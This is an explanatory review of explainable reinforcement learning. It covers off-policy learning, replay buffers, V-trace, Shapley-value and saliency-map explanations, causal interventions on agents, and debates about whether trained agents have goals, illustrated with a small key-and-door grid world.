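# Explaining what reinforcement-learning agents do and why, and how explanation affects their learning

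## Background: off-policy agents and what there is to explain

Explainable reinforcement learning is the study of methods that explain the behaviour of agents trained by trial and reward. A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that acts in an environment, such as a video game or a road network, and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Training adjusts the program to increase the total reward it collects over time. In most current agents, training adjusts a neural network that outputs an action, or a score for each possible action, without giving reasons. Some explanation methods trace how the network gets from its inputs to an action, while others explain why the action is worth taking by describing the outcomes it should bring.

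Engineers want explanations of an agent's behaviour mainly before they deploy it. In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) give the example of a self-driving car that brakes suddenly. The braking alone does not show whether the cause is an animal on the road or a failing sensor. Some researchers also build explanations into training, hoping that the agent will learn better. Many agents learn off-policy, which means they learn from experience gathered by another policy, often an earlier version of the same agent. Learning this way is efficient, but it makes the agent's behaviour harder to explain.

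### A small world with a key and a door

A robot lives in six cells.

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| A (start) | B | C (exit) |
| D | E (key) | F (pit) |

A locked door separates B from C. The robot picks up the key when it enters E, and the door opens if the robot has the key. The robot's choice may depend only on the state, which consists of its cell and whether it has the key. The actions are up, down, left and right. A move into a wall or the locked door leaves the robot where it was. The reward is 10 for reaching the exit, −10 for falling into the pit and −1 for every other move. The episode ends when the robot reaches the exit or falls into the pit.

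A policy is the rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Researchers compare policies by adding up future rewards with a discount. At a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step later counts for nine tenths as much. The route A, B, E, B, C brings rewards of −1, −1, −1 and 10, so its discounted total is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 7.29 = 4.58. The route through D takes the same number of moves and has the same discounted total.

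The Q-value of an action in a state is the total discounted future reward expected after taking it. With the best play afterwards, moving right from B with the key has a Q-value of 10. Moving up from E has a Q-value of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and moving right from E has one of −10. A robot with these numbers in a table needs only to pick the highest in each state. (When people in this field speak of what an agent "expects", they mean numbers of this kind.)

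Q-learning finds the numbers by trial. After each step from state $s$ to state $s'$ with reward $r$, it moves its estimate part of the way towards a better one:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Suppose that midway through training the estimate for going up from E is 2, and the best estimate in B with the key is 6. The robot goes up and receives a reward of −1. The target is −1 + 0.9 × 6 = 4.4, which exceeds the old estimate by 2.4. With a learning rate of 0.5, the new estimate is 3.2. The true value is 8, and the estimate will reach it as the estimate for B rises to 10.

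The maximum in the formula makes Q-learning off-policy. If the robot reaches B and randomly moves left, an action with an estimate of only 1, Q-learning still uses the maximum, 6. An on-policy algorithm such as SARSA uses the action the robot took, so its target would be −0.1 and its new estimate 0.95. SARSA's estimates are therefore lowered by the agent's own bad random moves, which is why an agent in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) looked paranoid to the people watching it.

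### Learning from old experience

A table works for six cells but not for video screens, so *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) replaces it with a neural network called the deep Q-network (DQN). The network takes the last four screens as input and outputs one Q-value per action. Training reduces the squared gap between the network's output and the same target as above, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$.

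The agent trains on transitions from a replay buffer, a store of past steps, each recorded as state, action, reward and next state. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) credits the idea to Lin in 1992. Mnih and colleagues kept the most recent million frames and drew random batches of 32. Each step could be used in many updates, and random drawing broke up the strong correlation between consecutive frames. The buffer also reduced a feedback loop between the agent's policy and its training data. Without a buffer, an agent that comes to prefer going left soon trains almost wholly on what happens on the left. If its preference then changes, its data changes too, and learning can oscillate or diverge. A buffer reduces this effect by averaging the data over many past policies. In Mnih and colleagues' experiment, the share of random moves fell from 100% to 10% over the first million frames, so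 when the buffer first filled, it held steps from policies that ranged from random to mostly purposeful.

An agent's performance also depends on which transitions the algorithm draws. *Prioritized Experience Replay* replaced uniform sampling with a scheme that replays some transitions more often, and its agent outperformed one using uniform replay on 41 of 49 Atari games. Offline reinforcement learning is the extreme case of off-policy learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed dataset and never acts during training.

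Actor-critic methods learn two functions. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the value of a state, which is the discounted future reward from that state. After each step, the algorithm adds the reward to the discounted value of the new state and compares the sum with the value of the old state. If the critic estimates a value of 5 for E and 8 for B with the key, then going up from E was worth −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2. This is 1.2 more than the critic's estimate for E, so the algorithm makes that move more probable.

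An actor-critic method that learns from old data must correct for the difference between the policy that recorded the data and the current one. Importance sampling does this by weighting each recorded action by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. Suppose an early policy moved at random in E, with probability 0.25 for each direction, while the current one goes up with probability 0.75, left or down with 0.1 each, and right, into the pit, with 0.05. A recorded move up then gets a weight of 3, and a recorded move into the pit gets a weight of 0.2. Over several steps these ratios multiply. Four steps at a ratio of 3 give a weight of 81, so a few records with high ratios can outweigh all the others.

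V-trace is a correction that tames these weights. Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, designed it for a system in which many copies of an agent gather experience while a central learner updates the network, so that the data are always a few updates out of date. For a stretch of $n$ steps starting at state $x_s$, the critic's training target is

$$v_s = V(x_s) + \sum_{t=s}^{s+n-1} \gamma^{t-s}\Big(\prod_{i=s}^{t-1} c_i\Big)\,\rho_t\,\big(r_t + \gamma V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t)\big)$$

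where $\rho_t$ and $c_i$ are the importance ratios, each cut off at a ceiling. The ceiling on $c$ affects only the speed of learning. The ceiling on $\rho$ changes what the critic learns: its values converge to those of a policy somewhere between the old one and the current one, in which each action's probability is proportional to the smaller of its current probability and the ceiling times its old one. With a ceiling of 1 and the figures above, that intermediate policy goes up from E with probability 0.5. The early policy did so with 0.25, and the current one does so with 0.75. Anyone who explains this agent's behaviour by citing its critic's values is therefore, strictly, describing a policy that never acted. When the data are only slightly stale the gap is small.

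### Why old experience complicates explanation

Many explanations compare what the agent did with what it does on average, and that average depends on whose experience is used to compute it. For example, a trained robot might follow the path A, B, E, B, C. It visits B once without the key and once with it, and goes right on one of the two visits, so the average probability of going right is 0.5. Knowing that the robot has the key raises the probability to 1, so the key gets a credit of 0.5. If the average is instead computed from a buffer full of early mistakes, in which nine out of ten visits to B were without the key, the baseline drops to 0.1 and the credit rises to 0.9, even though the agent and its decision are the same.

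*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) compares explanations learned from an agent's training buffer with explanations learned from fresh data. The explanations are Shapley values, which use a method from game theory to divide the credit for an action among the input features. The comparison used a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with only 53 states, small enough to compute the exact values. Importance sampling, which reweights the buffer's data, brought the explanations learned from the buffer closer to the exact ones. They were still less accurate than those learned from fresh data, since reweighting cannot add states that the buffer lacks.

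The agent's policy also changes during training. In a second experiment, Beechey and Şimşek trained the explanation model alongside the agent. With one or two explanation updates per policy update, explanation error spiked just as the agent's returns rose sharply, which is when a developer would most want to know what had changed. Ten or fifty explanation updates per policy update kept the error fairly low but required correspondingly more computation.

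An agent's replay buffer can also differ from the world. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed replay buffer and used a learned map of expected future states to show what its Q-values were based on. The agent greatly overestimated its chance of going bust and so stopped drawing cards too early. Simulating the game would have shown the actual results of drawing a card, but it would not have explained the agent's caution. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and treat an account of the agent's Q-values as an account of the world. If someone removes the lock from the robot's door after training, the robot will go on fetching the key. "It needs the key to get out" will still describe its Q-values correctly, even though the door no longer has a lock.

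A natural way to explain a learned habit is to find the experiences that produced it. This is difficult in online reinforcement learning because, as *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out, a training sample both updates the policy and affects which data the agent collects next, whereas standard attribution methods assume a fixed dataset. The paper's method avoids the problem by tracing a given version of the agent only to its most recent batch of experience.

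Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, illustrates the difficulty with a learner that chooses between two arms of a slot machine, starting with even odds and a learning rate of 0.5. Under Rege's update rule, one rewarded pull of the first arm raises the probability of pulling it again to about 0.73. If the learner had ignored that pull, the probability would have stayed at 0.5. An analyst can measure the pull's influence by replaying the recorded second round to a learner that ignored the first, or by letting that learner play the second round afresh. The two results can have opposite signs, and Rege proved that replaying logged data cannot in general recover the result of fresh play. It can when the learner affects future data only through action probabilities that the analyst knows, and the log covers the relevant actions. *RL-IF* (2026) extends attribution over many rounds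 of training and splits a sample's influence into its effect on the updates (the optimization effect) and its effect on later data (the sampling effect).

### Kinds of explanation and ways to test them

A local explanation concerns one decision, such as that the robot goes right from B because it holds the key. A global explanation describes the whole policy, for example that the robot fetches the key, returns to the door and stays out of F. Explanations also differ in when they arise. A built-in (or intrinsic) explanation comes from an agent whose policy people can read directly, such as a robot that runs on five if-then rules. A post hoc explanation comes after training and doesn't change the agent, as when someone fits a small decision tree to the choices of a finished network. An explanation module that trains beside the agent fits neither description neatly, because the policy stays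 opaque but the explanation has to be there from the start.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually determines the behaviour, and a plausible explanation can lack it. Suppose an engineer says that the robot goes right from B because it holds the key, and goes up from E for the same reason. If we switch off the key signal in the network's input while the robot is in B, a well-trained robot will go down instead, so the engineer is right about B. In E the robot always holds the key, because entering the cell picks it up. The network therefore didn't need to learn to use the signal there, and the robot may well go up even with the signal off. Researchers run the same kind of test at scale. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) reports that they commonly remove the features or time steps that an explanation marks as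 critical and check whether performance collapses, then remove the rest and check that it does not. The test is less reliable in cases like E, because no transition in the buffer shows the robot there without the key, and the network's output for that input is therefore a guess.

Switching off the signal was an intervention, which means setting a variable to a chosen value to see what changes. Interventions distinguish the causes of an outcome from variables that are only correlated with it. In the buffer, longer episodes are more often successful, because every episode that ends at the exit lasts at least four moves, while an episode can end in the pit after three. Giving the robot the key would open the door, but making it take more moves would not.

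A structural causal model represents such dependencies as a graph of variables, with an equation that determines each variable from its causes. For the robot, let $K$ be 1 if it holds the key, $O$ be 1 if the door opens for it, $M$ be 1 if it moves right from B, and $X$ be 1 if it reaches the exit. Then $O = K$ and $X = O \times M$. To predict what happens if a caretaker props the door open, we replace the first equation with $O = 1$ and keep the second. The robot then reaches the exit whenever it moves right from B, whether or not it holds the key.

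Ablation means removing or disabling one component to measure what it contributes. In a well-known case, *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that DQN's performance deteriorated severely when experience replay was disabled. The result of an ablation can depend on whether the component is removed before or after training, because a trained agent may rely on a component that the task does not require. If the trained robot that travels through B loses its key signal, so that its input always reads "no key", it will shuttle between B and E forever. But a new robot trained without the signal can do as well as the old one, by going through D to the key and always moving right from B.

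### From image classifiers to sequential decisions

The early explanation methods for deep agents came largely from image classification. An Atari agent turns a screen into a score for each action, much as a classifier turns a photograph into a score for each label, so tools built for classifiers could also be used on agents. Cheng and colleagues trace gradient-based saliency maps for agents to 2016. These are heat maps of the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. By 2018, Greydanus and colleagues were perturbing parts of Atari screens and measuring how much the policy changed. Researchers also applied two general-purpose tools to agents. LIME fits a simple linear model around a single input, and SHAP approximates Shapley values. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) found 54 works that explain an action by the importance of its inputs, of which 32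 used saliency maps and 15 used LIME or SHAP.

Yau and colleagues objected in 2020 that borrowed explanation methods show which parts of the current scene drive an action but not what the action is meant to achieve. This omission matters little for a classifier, whose label leads to no further states, but an agent's move may bring reward only after many later moves. Methods made for sequential decisions had begun to appear by then. Reward decomposition splits the reward into named parts and compares actions part by part, and causal models link an action to the later variables it affects. Other methods look for the critical moments in an episode. StateMask, from 2023, does this by training a second network to find the time steps at which the agent could act at random with little harm to its final reward.

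The older habits persist in Saulières's survey, which covers the literature up to 2024. It counts 176 works on whole policies, 90 on single actions and only 13 on sequences of actions. Saulières attributes this imbalance to the influence of classifier research, where a method explains either one decision or the entire model. Only 55 of 238 papers tested their method against another explanation method. Newer work has given sequences more attention. *TREX*, by Rajapakse and colleagues, cuts an agent's episodes into short stretches, groups similar ones, and trains small policies with one group left out at a time to see how each kind of behaviour affects the balance between goals, such as a simulated robot's speed and energy use.

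## How an agent acts and why it acts

Researchers can explain how an agent acts or why it acts, whether they are explaining a single action, a sequence or a whole policy. For example, the robot standing in B with the key is about to move right. A how-explanation, also called a mechanistic explanation, identifies what in the robot's input and network produces the move. In this case, the key signal is on, which makes the network's output for "right" the highest of the four. A why-explanation gives what the move should achieve. The key opens the door, and the exit behind it brings a reward of 10.

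A correct answer to one question can leave the other unanswered. Suppose one robot passes through B on its way to the key, so it has learned to go down from B without the key and right with it. A second robot reaches the key through D and enters B only when it has the key, and it has learned to move right from B regardless of the key signal. The why-explanation is the same for both robots, since moving right from B brings each of them 10, so it doesn't show how their networks differ. If an engineer switches off the key signal in B, the first robot goes down and the second still goes right.

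Suppose the engineer has traced every step in the first robot from the key signal to the output, a Q-value of 10 for moving right. The trace would look the same if the 10 came from a charging point in C instead of an exit, so the engineer has to look at the environment to learn what the number stands for. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), people who saw which inputs mattered most to an agent's network consistently mistook its goal for a different one.

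### Two meanings of "causal"

Researchers call both kinds of explanation causal, but they would test them by intervening on different things. A how-explanation is causal if setting one of the agent's inputs or internal units to a chosen value changes the action as the explanation implies. A why-explanation is causal if changing the environment, such as the door or the key, changes the result of the action as the explanation implies. Suppose a caretaker jams the lock after training. The how-explanation correctly implies that the robot will still move right from B, because its network and its input are the same as before. The why-explanation correctly implies that the move will now lose a point instead of gaining ten.

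Philosophers of science have studied how-explanations as mechanistic explanations. A mechanistic explanation of a clock identifies its parts, what each part does, and how their arrangement moves the hands. Predicting the movement is not enough to explain it. A falling barometer lets people predict a storm but doesn't explain it, since pushing the needle down by hand wouldn't cause one. Similarly, a unit in the robot's network might be active whenever the robot moves right without contributing to the move.

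One test for whether a part belongs to a mechanism runs in both directions. Changing the part should change what the whole system does, and changing what the system does should change the part. The unit passes if forcing it on sends a robot without the key to the right, and if giving the robot the key turns the unit on. (Some philosophers consider this test incoherent, since nobody can change a whole without changing some of its parts.)

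### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) distinguish three things an explanation can be about. Behaviour is the agent's choice of action in a given situation. An outcome is a measurable consequence of that behaviour, and they concentrate on the expected return, the discounted total of future rewards. A prediction is an estimate of an outcome by the agent or an outside observer.

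Their example is a self-driving car that follows road signs showing the direction and distance to its destination. At the first junction the sign points right and the car turns right, so the sign explains the car's behaviour. Turning left would have taken the car to the destination over the same distance, so the sign does not explain the distance travelled. The car ignores the distance on the sign, but an observer can use that distance to predict how long the journey will be.

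The key signal affects each of the three differently in the robot's world. Suppose we hide the signal whenever the robot is in B with the key, and let the robot act there as it does on average in B along the route A, B, E, B, C. It then moves right half the time, and otherwise goes down to E and returns to B to try again.

| Target | Quantity, in B with the key | Signal hidden | Signal visible |
|---|---|---|---|
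| Behaviour | Probability of moving right | 0.5 | 1 |
| Outcome | Expected return | 6.81 | 10 |
| Prediction | Critic's estimate of the return | 8.1 | 10 |

The outcome falls to 6.81 because the detours take extra moves and delay the reward. The prediction falls only to 8.1, the average value of the robot's two visits to B on that route (6.2 without the key and 10 with it). In that row we hide the signal only from the critic, and the robot moves as before.

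Explaining behaviour shows how an agent acts. Explaining an outcome partly shows why, because it measures how much the return depends on the robot having a piece of information, but it leaves out the events that bring the reward, such as the door opening. Predictions are relevant to both questions. The critic's estimate is part of what the agent expects, so it can help explain why the agent acts, while identifying which inputs raised the estimate explains how the critic produced it. According to Beechey and colleagues, earlier work that used Shapley values on agents often confused behaviour, outcomes and predictions, and did not explain outcomes.

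### An experiment that separates two causes

Two agents can behave identically for different reasons. Beechey and colleagues imagine a second car that turns right if the sign points right or if it reads "10 miles". The sign at the first junction does both, so an observer there could not tell the two cars apart. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) builds a case of this kind and resolves it with an intervention.

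Their agents moved through a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at the end of one arm. The episode ended when the agent reached the end of either arm. The floor was grass or sand, and in the two standard mazes, one floor type was always paired with a pill on the left and the other with a pill on the right. The team trained agent A only on these two mazes and agent B on all four combinations of floor and pill position. They then placed each agent in a standard maze, decided at random whether to move the pill to the other arm, and recorded where the agent went. In a second test, they randomized the floor instead of the pill's position. The probabilities below are estimates from 1,000 runs.

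| Condition and choice | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Watching only: pill on the left, agent goes left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Watching only: pill on the right, agent goes right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Experimenters put the pill on the left, agent goes left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Experimenters put the pill on the right, agent goes right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| Experimenters lay the "left" floor, agent goes left | 0.996 | 0.515 |
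| Experimenters lay the "right" floor, agent goes right | 0.987 | 0.497 |

Both agents collect the pill almost every time in the standard mazes. Moving the pill shows that agent B follows it and agent A follows the floor. To see why watching misses this, let $q_f$ be the probability that an agent goes left when the pill is on the left and the floor is of type $f$. For mazes with the pill on the left, watching gives a probability of going left of

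$$\sum_f q_f\,\Pr(\text{floor } f \mid \text{pill on the left})$$

while intervening gives

$$\sum_f q_f\,\Pr(\text{floor } f)$$

The two sums differ only in how they weight the floors. In the standard mazes, a pill on the left always comes with the same floor, so the first sum includes no case where a pill on the left appears with the other floor. The second sum gives each floor a weight of about one half. Agent A almost always goes left on one floor and almost never on the other, so the second sum is close to 0.5.

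Déletang and colleagues call such explanations mechanistic and say they explain why an agent acts as it does, but in the terms used here they are how-explanations. The experimenters moved an object in the world to change what the agent saw, then measured what the agent did.

The same approach can test a claim about an agent's internals without inspecting the network. In another maze, a cue at the start of a corridor indicated which way to turn at the end. An agent with internal memory and one without it both chose correctly nearly every time. The experimenters then pushed each agent to the opposite wall partway along the corridor. The agent with memory still reached the correct end with probability 0.996. The agent without memory had relied on which wall it was near to choose its turn, and its probability of reaching the correct end fell to 0.107 for one cue and 0.004 for the other.

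The worlds were small, and Déletang and colleagues had designed agent A to have its flaw. They already suspected that it was following the floor. An analyst who only moved the pill would learn that agent A ignores it, but would still have to find out what the agent follows instead, which the team says can be much harder.

### How people explain self-driving cars

Anyone watching agent A in a standard maze would probably say that it was going for the pill. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) measured how readily people talk about machines this way. They made short animated videos of 14 traffic scenarios, each with one car highlighted in blue. In the first part of the study, 54 people watched seven scenarios each. In their own words, they described what the blue car did, explained why it took these actions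 over others to reach its goal, explained how the situation influenced it, and described changes that would have made it act differently. Half of them read that the blue car was self-driving, and the other half read only that it was a car. In the second part, 382 other people rated the explanations but not the descriptions of what the car did.

People mentioned purposes even when nobody had asked for them. Of 361 plain descriptions, 138 (38%) contained phrases such as "in order to" or "wait to". This figure is rough because the list of phrases also included "have to" and "need to", and because the participants had been told where the car was going before they wrote. Of the 986 rated explanations, 73% combined at least two kinds of explanation.

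Raters scored explanations of purposes and explanations of influences about equally well, and both slightly higher than descriptions of what would have changed the car's actions. The best predictor of a high rating was how far raters thought the explanation referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions, whatever the writer had been asked to explain. Whether the writer had read that the car was self-driving made no detectable difference.

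A satisfying explanation may not be useful, and Gyevnar and colleagues leave open whether explanations that refer to purposes help people predict what a car will do. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, tested a related question with a language model as the reader. In their system, a language model queries a driving simulator, for example about what would happen without a certain car, and then writes an explanation of the cars' behaviour. For four of the five models that wrote explanations, the reader's accuracy in identifying goals rose by 23% over the baselines. Its accuracy in predicting actions was about the same.

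### Whether agents have purposes

One objection to explaining an agent's actions by their purposes is that this credits the agent with goals it may not have, as it would with agent A. Gyevnar and colleagues add that a sentence such as "the car wanted to avoid the pedestrian" may lead people to treat the car as human, and that a company could use such language to distract from its own responsibility for an accident.

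Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure objectively whether a system has a goal. One method they criticize, from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), scores a system by how well its actions fit the assumption that it is pursuing a given goal. They point out that in a maze without cheese, every path is equally good for finding cheese, so a mouse wandering at random looks the same as one searching for it. Goals can also be more or less specific. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese or any food, and its behavior fits all three. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

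One reply is that we can explain behaviour by its purpose when doing so correctly predicts how the behaviour would change under intervention. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it is not an agent because it will not adapt if someone widens the pipe. The paper contrasts the rock with a mouse that can go left or right on ice and slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 by going right and 0.3 by going left. If experimenters lower the 0.9 to 0.1 and the mouse has time to learn this, it will start going left. We could predict this switch if we thought the mouse went right to get the cheese, but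 not if we thought it went right out of habit.

This reply creates a problem for trained agents, whose policies are fixed once training ends. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a fixed policy generally fails their test, while the policy together with its training process passes. For example, the trained robot still fetches the key after someone removes the lock, whereas a robot trained afresh in that world would go straight from A through B to the exit. "It fetches the key in order to open the door" is therefore a good guide to what training would produce in a changed world, but a poor guide to what the finished robot will do there. For a finished agent, a purpose predicts behaviour only under changes that the agent can observe and has learned to respond to, as agent B had with the pill.

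It is also still hard to tell how specific an agent's goal is. Moving the pill distinguishes an agent that follows the pill from one that follows the floor, but not from one that follows any small object. Each further candidate goal needs its own experiment. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that experiments can identify an agent's goal in principle, but only under strong assumptions. For example, the agent must act optimally and generalise perfectly to new environments, and the observer must be free to design those environments. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how well an agent's past behaviour can predict its behaviour in new environments, even assuming that a model of the world guides the agent. A claim about an agent's goal is therefore most useful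 with a list of the changes used to test it.

### Explaining recurring behaviour

Some faults appear only over many choices. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) imagine a music recommender that works well except that it answers 10% of requests with the same song, "The Final Countdown". Each choice of the song is unremarkable, so an explanation of one choice would miss the fault. An explanation of the whole policy would cover so much else that the fault would be hard to notice. They propose explaining the recurring pattern itself, an approach they call Behavior-Explainable Reinforcement Learning.

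To do this, the user first has to turn the pattern into a number. A behaviour measure $m(\pi)$ is any function that assigns a policy $\pi$ a number, which is higher when the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. For tailgating, the user collects situations in which the agent's car is close behind another and averages the probability that the agent does not slow down. If the agent would slow down with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in three such situations, its probabilities of not slowing down are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and the measure is their average, 0.4. A contrastive question such as "why overtake instead of staying in lane?" becomes a question about why the agent is more likely to overtake than to stay in lane.

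The measure depends only on the agent's action probabilities, so computing it requires no new driving. It is also differentiable with respect to the network's parameters, so Rachum and colleagues propose adapting the method from *A Snapshot of Influence* to find the training records that strengthened a behaviour. The proposal changes what researchers explain, but they can still ask either how the network produces a pattern or why the pattern brings reward.

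In a demonstration, an agent learned to drive on a simulated four-lane highway, with rewards for speed and for keeping right and a penalty for collisions. Over the first four million steps it learned to avoid collisions, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.85. It then learned to drive faster and crashed more often, because the extra reward for speed outweighed the penalties. The researchers built a measure of this behaviour from six situations in which the agent's choice led to a crash two steps later, and tracked it through training. They found the explanation by examining the rewards, and have not yet implemented a method for explaining such a measure.

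Choosing the situations in which to measure an agent's behaviour is also difficult. If a user measures overtaking by how often the agent changes lanes 20 metres behind another car, an agent that always overtakes at 10 metres may get a low score. An agent's action probabilities may be arbitrary in situations it never reaches, so a measure that includes those situations can be misleading.

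## Which inputs drive an action

The simplest how-explanation names the inputs that an action depends on. For the robot in B, an engineer can find them by switching off the key signal and watching what the robot does. But an Atari screen has thousands of pixels, and few of them affect the action on their own, so researchers need a systematic way to change the input and a rule for dividing credit among the pixels.

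### Blurring the screen

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) made saliency maps by blurring one small patch of the screen at a time. They preferred a blur to a grey square because a square adds edges, while a blur mostly removes information. For example, blurring the ball in Pong makes its position less certain.

For a patch centred on pixel $(i,j)$, they ran the network on the original screen $I$ and on the blurred screen $I_{ij}$, and computed

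$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert z(I) - z(I_{ij}) \rVert^2$$

where $z$ is the list of raw scores that the network later converts into action probabilities. If the blur changes the scores for left, right and fire from 2, 1 and 0 to 1, 2 and 0, the saliency is ½ × (1 + 1 + 0) = 1. Repeating this at every fifth pixel gives a map for the actor. The same calculation on the critic's estimate gives a map of what affects the predicted return.

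The formula adds up changes to all the scores, whether or not they affect the choice. A blur that raises all three scores by 2 gets a saliency of 6, although the action probabilities stay the same. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) describes a similar ambiguity in networks that output Q-values, since each Q-value reflects both how good the state is and how good the action is. Blurring an enemy might raise every Q-value and leave the best action unchanged.

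Greydanus and colleagues tested their saliency maps on agents with a known flaw. They added pixels to the top of the screen that encoded an expert agent's most probable action, and trained agents to imitate the expert. Control agents had random values in the same pixels. Both kinds played at or above the human baseline, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching. The maps clearly distinguished them because only the flawed agents depended on the hints. The researchers then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind. After the plain videos, 35.5% picked the control agent as having the more robust strategy, and after videos with saliency maps, 58.1% did.

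The maps also suggested what agents had learned. Strong Breakout agents often dig a tunnel through one side of the brick wall, so that the ball bounces along the top and breaks many bricks. The critic's saliency became concentrated on that part of the wall shortly before the agent dug through it, which seemed to show that the agent recognised tunnels and aimed at them.

### Testing the tunnel story

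Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested this conclusion using a version of Breakout in which they could move the ball, paddle and bricks. If the agent recognises tunnels, a tunnel should stay salient wherever it is. But the tunnel's saliency fell when they shifted the whole brick pattern left and rose when they shifted it right. The paddle's position on the right could have caused this, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left. The original saliency pattern still did not reappear, which showed that the saliency had depended on where the tunnel was on the screen.

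Atrey and colleagues' result shows that the saliency map is not evidence that the agent aims at tunnels in general. But they measured saliency, not where the agent sent the ball, so their result does not show how the agent plays when a tunnel is in an unusual place.

Two more tests used Amidar, a maze game with enemies. In the first, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to keep its place on a memorised route. The researchers froze the score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These interventions changed the agent's rewards by different amounts, but the saliency of the score over time stayed close to the original. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was only 0.04 to 0.27, so the saliency map gave almost no indication of how the agent would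 behave. The second test examined enemies near the player, which had seemed more salient to people watching. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed only weak correlations between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency, some positive and some negative, and moving the enemies had almost no effect on their saliency.

Few researchers had run such tests. Atrey and colleagues found 11 papers that relied on saliency maps to make a total of 46 claims about agents. Of these claims, 40 offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only 3 came with further experimental evidence. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to form hypotheses, then testing them by experiment. This fits the success with the hint pixels, where the map only had to show that a region mattered, because the researchers already knew what the pixels encoded.

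### Dividing the credit

Blurring one patch at a time can also mismeasure how much each input matters when inputs work together. The robot's state has two features, its cell and whether it has the key. On the route A, B, E, B, C, it moves right, down, up and then right. The table gives the average probability of an action over the moves that match what we know about the state.

| What we know | Moving right, when the robot is in B with the key | Moving up, when the robot is in E with the key |
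|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Only the cell | 0.5 | 1 |
| Only that it has the key | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In B, knowing both features raises the probability of moving right from 0.5 to 1, so there is 0.5 of credit to divide between them. Hiding the key alone lowers the probability by 0.5, and so does hiding the cell alone. Crediting each feature with its full drop would give out 1 in total, twice the credit available.

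Shapley values avoid this by revealing the features one at a time, crediting each with the change it makes, and averaging over every order. If we reveal the cell first, it gets 0 and the key gets 0.5. If we reveal the key first, the credits are the other way round. Each feature's Shapley value is therefore 0.25. (The earlier example gave the key 0.5 because it took the cell as known.)

In E, revealing the cell first gives the cell 0.75 and the key 0. Revealing the key first gives the key 0.25 and the cell 0.5. The averages are 0.625 for the cell and 0.125 for the key. The key would get this credit even if the network ignored the key signal in E, because a robot that has the key is more likely to be in E. Shapley values computed this way measure how much a feature helps an observer predict the action, which can differ from how much the network uses that feature.

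For $n$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

where $F$ is the set of all features, $C$ is a set of known ones, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $C$ come before $i$. The function $v$, called the characteristic function, supplies the numbers in the table. To explain behaviour, Beechey and Şimşek use

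$$v(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s^C)\,\pi(s', a)$$

Here $\pi(s',a)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s'$. The weight $p^\pi(s' \mid s^C)$ is how often the agent is in $s'$, among the visited states that match $s$ on the known features. So the hidden features take values from states the agent encounters, which avoids unnatural inputs such as a half-blurred screen.

The exact calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out. Two features need four rows in the table. A third would double that, since each row would appear once with the new feature known and once with it hidden. With 36 features there are about 69 billion rows, and each is an average over many states.

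### Approximating Shapley values with FastSVERL

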